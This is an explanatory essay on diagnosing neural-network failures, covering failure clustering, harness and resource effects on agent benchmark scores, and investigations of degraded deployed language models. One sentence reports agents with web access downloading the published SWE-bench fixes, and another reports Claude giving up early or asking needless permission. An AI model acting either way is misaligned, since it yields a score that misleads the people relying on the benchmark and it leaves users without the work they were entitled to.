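HUDD analyzes only failures, so it can't show whether a feature they share is just as common among successes. Suppose 90 of the 100 missed pedestrians in a cluster wear dark coats. If 90% of the pedestrians the detector found wear them too, the coats don't explain the misses. If only 30% do, the coats are a more likely cause, though poor evening light could still be a confounder. For the head-pose network, an engineer could use the simulator to render the same heads in the same positions with their mouths closed. If the network then gave the right answers, visible teeth would be a triggering condition.

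The number of clusters can also differ from the number of causes. HUDD put gazes near a border into two clusters. Conversely, two causes can share a cluster. A dark coat and dim light both reduce contrast, for example, so a network might process the two kinds of failure in much the same way.

### Turning a cluster into a rule

Someone inspecting a cluster may notice that all the drivers have turned their heads but miss that the light also comes from one side. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) introduces SEDE, a method that describes each cluster by simulator settings. It starts with clusters that HUDD has formed from real photographs. The photographs have no recorded settings, so SEDE searches for simulated images that the network processes in the same way.

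This requires a test of whether a new image belongs to a cluster. The test finds the cluster's most central image, the one with the smallest average distance to the others, and measures the distance from it to the farthest image in the cluster. A simulated image belongs if its relevance map is no farther than that from the central image.

SEDE finds such images with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of settings, such as the angle of the head and the position of the lamp. The program renders the image, runs the network on it and computes its relevance map. It then mixes and slightly alters the settings of the better candidates to produce new ones, and repeats this 100 times. There are three searches for each cluster:

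1. The first looks for up to 25 images that belong to the cluster but have settings as different from each other as possible. Without this variety, all the images might show people with blue eyes, and eye colour would look like a cause.
2. The second looks for an image close to each of these that also belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail.
3. The third looks for an image as close as possible to each failure on which the network is right.

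A rule-learning algorithm called PART then finds the settings that separate the failures from the successes. Under its rules in one example, a network fails if the head is turned to one side by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by at least 13.34 degrees. The successes help locate the edge of the failure region because they lie just outside it.

But because the two sets of images are similar, PART can't use anything they have in common. If the people in both sets are looking up, the rules will leave that out, even though the network might do well when people look down. SEDE therefore adds the range that each setting missing from the rules had among the failures. These ranges show only where SEDE found failures, not that the network would succeed outside them.

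Fahmy and colleagues tried SEDE on two head-pose networks and one that locates facial features. Accuracy was up to 80% lower on simulated images that matched SEDE's rules than on random ones. Retraining on new images generated from the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

The drop comes from setting the conditions and measuring the result, which is evidence that HUDD's clusters don't provide. It shows that certain combinations of settings are dangerous in the simulator, but not which setting in a combination causes the failures. An engineer could find out by starting from images on which the network fails and changing the settings in a rule one at a time.

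It is less certain that the rules explain the original photographs. SEDE assumes that a simulated face with a similar relevance map fails for the same reason as a real one. An improvement on real photographs after retraining would support this assumption, but the head-pose networks were tested on 500 real photographs of a single person. The method is also slow. On average, the three searches took 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

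### Sorting failures by appearance instead

HUDD's clusters depend on the relevance maps and the clustering algorithm, and other choices might work better. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 combinations in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so they could check whether the clusters matched those causes. The six networks they tested included one that estimates a steering angle and one that detects children left alone in a car.

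Some combinations used relevance maps. Others used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, or from a general-purpose image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best combination reduced features from such a classifier to a few dimensions with UMAP, which keeps similar images close together, and then grouped them with DBSCAN, which treats regions crowded with images as clusters.

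With the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. They worked well even for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures. In an earlier user study by the same group, people needed to look at only five random images per cluster to identify the causes correctly.

The best combination therefore didn't use the failing network's activations. Sobolewski and colleagues similarly found that, with robots, the type of condition was easier to see in features of the input image than in those of the robot's own policy. A likely reason is that poor lighting and bad camera settings change how the whole picture looks. A general-purpose classifier retains much of this information, while a network trained for one task may have learned to discard it.

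However, the known causes in the comparison changed how an image looks, which favours methods that group images by appearance. An image of an eye looking along the border between two directions looks ordinary, and is difficult only because the network's classes divide the directions there. Relevance maps grouped such cases in the HUDD study, but a general-purpose classifier might not.

### Which neurons respond to a condition?

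Researchers can also start with the conditions and look for neurons that respond to them, rather than clustering the failures to find conditions. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) does this by computing Sobol indices for the activations of single neurons.

The researchers studied three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, and altered photographs in several ways at once. One set of changes was erasing a rectangle, sharpening, shifting the pixels, converting to greyscale and blurring. Another varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and added mirroring, rotation and a local blur. They also treated the order of the changes and the class of the object as factors. AlexNet processed about 2.4 million altered images for the first set alone. In a second version of the experiment, some changes were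 either applied or left out, which made the factors dependent, so the researchers also divided the variance with Shapley values.

In layers closer to the output, the object's class explained more of the variance and the image changes generally explained less. One would expect this of a network that learns to recognise objects in any lighting. But some neurons deep in the networks responded strongly to changes such as converting the image to greyscale or erasing a rectangle from it.

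A strong response doesn't mean that the change causes errors. The researchers measured each network's accuracy when they made one change at a time:

| | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 56.3% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| Mirrored | 56.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Rectangle erased | 39.7% | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| Greyscale | 34.0% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Altered hue | 33.9% | 51.6% | 55.3% |

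Mirroring produced clear patterns of sensitivity in the neurons but had almost no effect on accuracy. An engineer who found neurons that respond to mirroring might have wrongly suspected that mirrored scenes cause failures.

To check whether the sensitive neurons mattered for errors, Kharyuk and colleagues multiplied the activations by masks based on the sensitivity values, which could weaken or amplify, for instance, the neurons most sensitive to blur. They measured accuracy on ordinary and altered images under each mask, then computed the correlation between the two accuracies across masks. If blur-sensitive neurons matter especially for blurred images, weakening or amplifying them should affect accuracy on blurred and ordinary images differently, and the correlation should be low.

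Matching the mask to the change gave the lowest correlation mainly for blur, greyscale, erasing and hue, and not in every network. With Shapley values, for example, ResNet18 showed no such effect for greyscale. Masks for saturation and hue had similar effects, so the test could not separate the two. For mirroring, the correlations were close to 1, which agrees with its negligible effect on accuracy. The total indices, which include interactions between changes, rarely matched a mask to its own change. For some conditions, then, the indices pick out neurons that affect accuracy, but an engineer has to check each condition by interfering with the neurons.

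In one case, the neurons also gave some indication of which mistakes a condition would produce. The AlexNet outputs most sensitive to erasing a rectangle, by the first-order Sobol index, included those for "screen", "television" and "monitor", which all have a blank rectangle in the middle. The researchers then amplified the activations most sensitive to erasing while the network processed images with an erased rectangle, and measured the overlap between its five most likely answers and the five most sensitive classes on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.07 when they amplified the most sensitive half of the activations and 0.14 when they amplified the most sensitive tenth. For most other image changes, it stayed below 0.02.

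This suggests that AlexNet may mistake a partly covered object for a screen. An engineer could test that without access to the neurons by covering part of an object with a plain rectangle, then with an irregular shape of the same area. If the rectangle produced many more "screen" answers, both its shape and the missing part of the picture would be contributing to the errors.

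## How much of an AI agent's score comes from the test setup?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by reading a program's files, running its tests and correcting the code. Its benchmark score depends on much more than the model's weights. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it with one harness and 78% with another, using the same weights, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The second score rose to 95%, again with the same weights, after the benchmark's team corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth that was impossible to reproduce.

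These are the main operating conditions of an agent evaluation:

| Condition | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Harness | The standing instructions, the retries and when the agent stops |
| Context management | Which earlier steps the model can still see |
| Tools | Whether the agent can edit files, run programs or search the web |
| Computing resources | How much memory and processor time the agent's programs get |
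| Limits | How long the agent may work, and how long each response may be |
| Sampling | How randomly the model picks each word |
| Scoring rule | Which results count as correct |

Context management and tools are usually part of the harness, which some researchers call a scaffold.

The same weights can earn different scores because the model only turns text into more text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write this down formally. At step $t$, the harness $h$ builds a context $c_t$ from the goal $g$, the observations up to that point $o_{\leq t}$ and a stored memory $\mu_t$. The model $M$ then produces an output $y_t$:

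$$c_t=\text{Context}_h(g,o_{\leq t},\mu_t),\qquad y_t\sim M(\cdot\mid c_t)$$

The weights fix the model $M$, but the harness determines the context $c_t$ at each step. The harness also carries out the action specified in the model's output and adds the result to the next context, so an early difference can affect every later step.

Operating conditions can even change which ability a benchmark measures. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in public software. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded these runs and cut off the network.

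Question-answering benchmarks are less sensitive to the setup than agent benchmarks. Epoch AI tested one model on 198 science questions with different prompts and sampling settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent benchmark, changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

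### More memory, higher scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a controlled test of one operating condition, computing resources. The test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks require an agent to write programs, install software and run tests. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. An evaluator can set how much memory the container is guaranteed and the limit at which the system shuts it down.

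Anthropic had set both the guaranteed resources and the hard limit to the amount the benchmark recommends for each task, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also differed from the official leaderboard's, which uses a more lenient system.

The researchers then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from this strict limit to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The main results were:

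| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes, but the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

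Beyond three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Preventing crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, so most of it must have come from attempts that would otherwise have failed without crashing. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start demanding programs and run heavy test suites.

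A test's memory limit can favour some models over others. In one task, fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works under a generous limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory before they have written any of their solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

Anthropic advises setting the memory limit that triggers a shutdown above the guaranteed amount, but only as far as scores at the two levels stay within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that means a limit of about three times the recommended amount. This is sensible, but a difference within noise isn't necessarily zero. If one evaluator tests a model at the recommended amount and another tests a rival at three times that amount, a 2-point lead for the rival could still come from the extra memory.

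The purpose of the score also determines whether a memory limit is noise or part of the test. If a company will run the agent on large machines, crashes under a tight limit are weak evidence of how the agent will perform there. But if the company will run thousands of agents on small machines, staying within the limit is one of the skills each agent needs, so the score under the tight limit is the relevant one. The evaluator should match the limit to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the agent is meant to run in, and publish the limit with the score.

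The turning point will differ between benchmarks. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the score rose by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, but its size varied, and the company has not rigorously tested for it in models from other developers.

### Chance or the harness?

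An agent's score also varies between runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two sampling settings on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of these 12 setups ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each setup, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

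One of the sampling settings was a temperature of 0, at which the model should always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The scores still varied, because the computation behind a model's output is not perfectly repeatable. In one task, an agent had to change how the web framework Django splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the agent began planning to search for a particular piece of code in one run and to look through the source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

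Repeated runs make it possible to separate this variation from the effect of a condition. The model DeepSWE solved 31.4% of the tasks on average with the harness nano-agent and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. The standard deviations across the ten runs were 1.0 and 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the averages is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{10}+\frac{1.5^2}{10}}\approx 0.57$$

The 3.0-point difference is more than five times its standard error, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it. The 95% interval is about 1.8 to 4.2 points. This interval accounts only for variation between repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, and the difference could be larger or smaller on other tasks.

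If each harness had been run only once, the difference between their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and nano-agent would have scored higher in about one comparison in 20. In the actual runs, the best of the ten with nano-agent scored 32.4%, which was higher than the worst with R2E-Gym, at 31.6%.

The same reasoning shows how many runs an evaluator needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference to detect, the number of runs for each agent is:

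$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

Evaluators need to repeat a run even when its result is statistically significant. Liu and Han tested the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with three harnesses on 445 tasks. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, the model scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a significant difference (p = 0.024). An evaluator who had seen only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

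### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, one model received two very different scores from the same organisation. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The score measures how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for OpenAI's model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
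|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the two setups is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort.

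ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, considers it the model's job to decide what to remember. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. The Standard harness also treats all providers' models alike. On this reading, Astra's score is 62.7%, and the increase to 99.9% depends on software that OpenAI designed for its own models.

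OpenAI had argued for the opposite reading in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so on this reading the official harness tested Sol under conditions it was never meant for. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

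OpenAI has an interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same pattern. The adapter is designed to preserve what the model has already worked out, so the 99.9% score is good evidence that the weights can solve the games. The 62.7% score then mostly reflects how well Astra can keep track of a game through its own notes. That is a real ability, and it matters to anyone who plans to use the model through a minimal interface. The higher score is more relevant to customers who will use OpenAI's own software.

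Neither organisation reports separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction, so it is unclear which matters more. An experimenter could find out by switching on each one alone, then both together.

The two scores also led to a mistake in the press. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on the same harness was still large, at 54.9 points, but comparing scores from different harnesses overstated it by about 37 points.

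### Do model rankings survive a change of harness?

If every harness raised or lowered all models' scores equally, the choice of harness would not affect their ranking. Testing this requires running several models with each of several harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) partly does this, reporting 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Most benchmarks had only one harness, but a test of web browsing had two. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

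The leaderboard's team later compared two harnesses on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench, before correcting the grading. The score of Opus 4.1 with Claude Code comes from the leaderboard's page *Claude Code*:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 fell from first place to last, but its score changed by only 9 points, or four tasks, which could be chance. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points, or 16 tasks, and the team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, its own product, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

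Zhang and colleagues provide a complete grid. They ran four models in four harnesses, with four repetitions, on six benchmarks (one of the models could not take two of them). These are the average scores on 45 tasks from SWE-bench:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
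| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

DeepSeek ranks first and Kimi last with Codex CLI, but with OpenCode, MiniMax ranks first, Kimi second and DeepSeek third. The model accounts for 34% of the variance in these 16 scores, the harness for 34% and their interaction for 32%, calculated in the same way as for the pedestrian detectors. *MedicalHarness* (2026) calls the sum of the last two the harness share, which here is 66%.

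Chance probably accounts for little of the interaction, which has a variance of about 60 squared percentage points. Each score is an average of four runs, so even if every attempt had been a coin flip, chance would have added only about 8 to that variance on average.

Other studies have found much smaller harness effects. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages differed by up to 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times that of harness effects.

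Averages like these can hide a harness that helps one model and hurts another. That was not the main reason the average harness effect was small in *InfoOrgBench*, because the scores of seven of its nine models differed by at most 2.3 points between harnesses. The choice of models also matters, since comparing very strong models with very weak ones makes any harness effect look small.

A poor connection between harness and benchmark can also make a harness look worse than it is. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own experiment, they ran seven models with three widely used, unmodified harnesses, and no harness consistently scored highest. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the agent without changes. Switching the model changed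 the outcome of 26%.

The evidence doesn't support a general figure for how much of a score comes from the harness. Large effects occur in particular combinations of model and harness, which an engineer has to examine individually. Counting crashes won't reveal all of these effects. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4% with OpenCode but 12.0% with Codex CLI, although every Codex attempt ended normally. With Pi CLI it scored 11.9%, and in 40.5% of those attempts the model at some point stated in its reasoning what it would do next, then produced no action. The affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this failure explains little of the gap with OpenCode.

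Liu and Han found a possible explanation for why Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses. OpenCode stops when a response reaches the maximum length, whereas Claude Code asks the model to continue. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and all but one failed. The researchers then raised the maximum length and repeated the 73 tasks on which any attempt had been cut off. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits the explanation, but the p-value is 0.076, so more runs are needed to confirm it.

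## How are faults in a deployed language model traced to the service or the weights?

When a language model's answers get worse, its users usually can't tell whether the weights have changed. They send requests to the provider's API, the interface programs use to reach the model, and get text back. To produce that text, the provider's software picks a server, runs the network on some kind of chip and chooses each token from the probabilities the network computes. A product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds its own software around the model, called a harness. A fault in any of these can make the model seem less capable.

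Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two investigations into faults in deployed language models, and in both it traced the faults to something other than the weights. Even a service without faults gives varying answers, and an investigator has to know how much they vary.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Agents behave differently from run to run even at a temperature of 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this mainly to how busy the server is.

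Computers round the numbers in these calculations, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, the software can compute each sum on one processor core. If it is small, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy, then add up the partial results. The batch size therefore affects the order of the additions and, through rounding, the result. The same batch gives the same result, but users can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment.

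Such small differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This made the service slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of these calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

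Both birthplaces are correct, so a different answer isn't necessarily worse. But a rounding difference early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that accuracy can change with the batch size and with the number and version of the graphics chips. Two different answers to the same prompt are therefore not evidence of a fault, so an investigator has to compare many answers.

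### Three bugs at once

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent enough for the company to investigate. It found three faults:

| Fault | Models affected | Dates |
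|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix on September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Likely tokens dropped | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 |
| | Possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; Opus 3 rolled back on September 12 |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.

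About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can affect many users when each user sends many of them. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors were not independent, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. As a result, some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

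The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests this fault or the third one affected.

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0 and added a workaround. The company later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped.

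In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. This bug was in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If the method drops the first, the output has to be one of the two unlikely tokens. Because batch size depends on how busy a server is, the bug could appear and disappear as demand changed.

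### How Anthropic found the causes

The faults differed in their symptoms, their dates, and the models and platforms they affected. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their own services. The second and third faults never occurred there, and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Someone using Sonnet 4 through Google could correctly report that nothing was wrong while a Claude Code user complained of constant errors, and these reports would have seemed contradictory to anyone looking for a single cause.

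If the same model produces stray Thai characters on one service but not on another, the fault is probably in the service rather than in the weights. An outsider could have made this comparison in late August by sending the same prompts to both services.

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the compiler bug. Its engineers reduced the problem to a short piece of code, and the same code gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. The bug was hard to isolate because it could disappear when they turned on debugging tools or changed what ran before it. They fixed it by replacing the approximate method with an exact one.

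The evidence is less complete for individual models. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Sonnet 4 also had the other two faults, and Anthropic began fixing them within two days of each other, so no one can tell from the model's better answers in September how much harm each fault had done.

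Another possible explanation was that Anthropic deliberately lowered quality when demand was high. The company denies ever doing this, and the three bugs are enough to explain the drop in quality. But only Anthropic can check its servers, so outsiders have to take its word.

Anthropic's standard tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from random variation in test scores. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and ruins half of those answers. On a test with one request per question, the score drops by at most 0.4 points. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting that drop reliably takes about 220 runs before the change and 220 after it. Tests on separate servers would miss a routing error, so Anthropic decided to run its evaluations continuously on the servers its customers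 use.

Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that nobody had reported as feedback. Engineers often needed these unreported conversations to reproduce a bug.

### Worse answers from an unchanged model

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that an AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". This time Anthropic concluded that its API and the servers behind it were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, names three changes to the product instead:

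| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old setting because of their feedback. It doesn't report how much the change had reduced quality.

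The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, and a cache makes this cheap. The cached copy is gone after an hour, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

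Anthropic needed more than a week to find this bug. It had passed code reviews and automated tests, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

The third change was one instruction in the system prompt, the text that Claude Code sends with every request. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

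Anthropic measured and published only this one of the three effects. When a team runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, but Anthropic doesn't report how many runs it made or how much the scores varied.

If the list of three changes is complete, complaints should have become rarer between April 10 and 16, when none of the changes was in effect for users with the latest version. Daily complaint counts would show whether they did, but Anthropic's account doesn't include any.

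### What 6,852 session files can show

Claude Code stores a log of each session on the user's computer, so users can look for a decline themselves. In the best-known analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the programmer benvanik (2026) had Claude examine 6,852 session files from four software projects. TechRadar, in *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, attributes the findings to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD. But according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Laurenzo filed the complaint and Ben Vanik analysed the data.

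The logs show a large change in behaviour:

| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

According to the analysis, the fault came from a reduction in the model's thinking. Between March 5 and 12, Claude Code gradually stopped showing users this thinking, and complaints grew in the same week. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that the change only hid the text and did not affect how much the model thought.

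The analysis's own figures support him on this point. Each block of thinking comes with a signature, and in 7,146 blocks with visible text, longer thinking had longer signatures (a correlation of 0.97), so the signatures can be used to estimate the length of hidden thinking. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12. Most of that drop came before Claude Code hid any thinking.

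The analysis acknowledges this and argues that hiding the text concealed an earlier cut. The mechanism it named was at least partly right, since Anthropic later confirmed that it had lowered the default effort and that a bug had deleted earlier reasoning, both of which gave the model less thinking to work with. But the decline began before any of the changes that Anthropic lists. Claude read 6.3 files per edit in the week of February 2 and 3.2 in the week of February 23. By the week of March 30 the figure had halved again, to 1.6. Anthropic's three changes can account only for the second halving.

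Several things could explain the first half. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, and the analysis doesn't separate sessions by model, so some of the decline could come from new weights. The baseline is only two weeks long because most of the January logs were lost. In the few days of January that remain, the ratio was 21.8, so it was already falling steeply in the period treated as good.

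The programmer's work also changed. In February, the programmer ran one to three sessions at a time. In March, it was often more than five, across ten projects, and API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. New projects may need fewer reads per edit, and someone supervising ten agents may interrupt them more often for reasons unrelated to the model.

Other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early or asking needless permission was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the programmer wrote it in response to these incidents, so it may not have been running earlier. Searching the old logs for the same phrases would show whether the behavior was new. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic rationed thinking at busy hours, since the estimated amount varied almost ninefold over the day, but the highest hourly value, at 1 am,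 comes from just 13 blocks of thinking.

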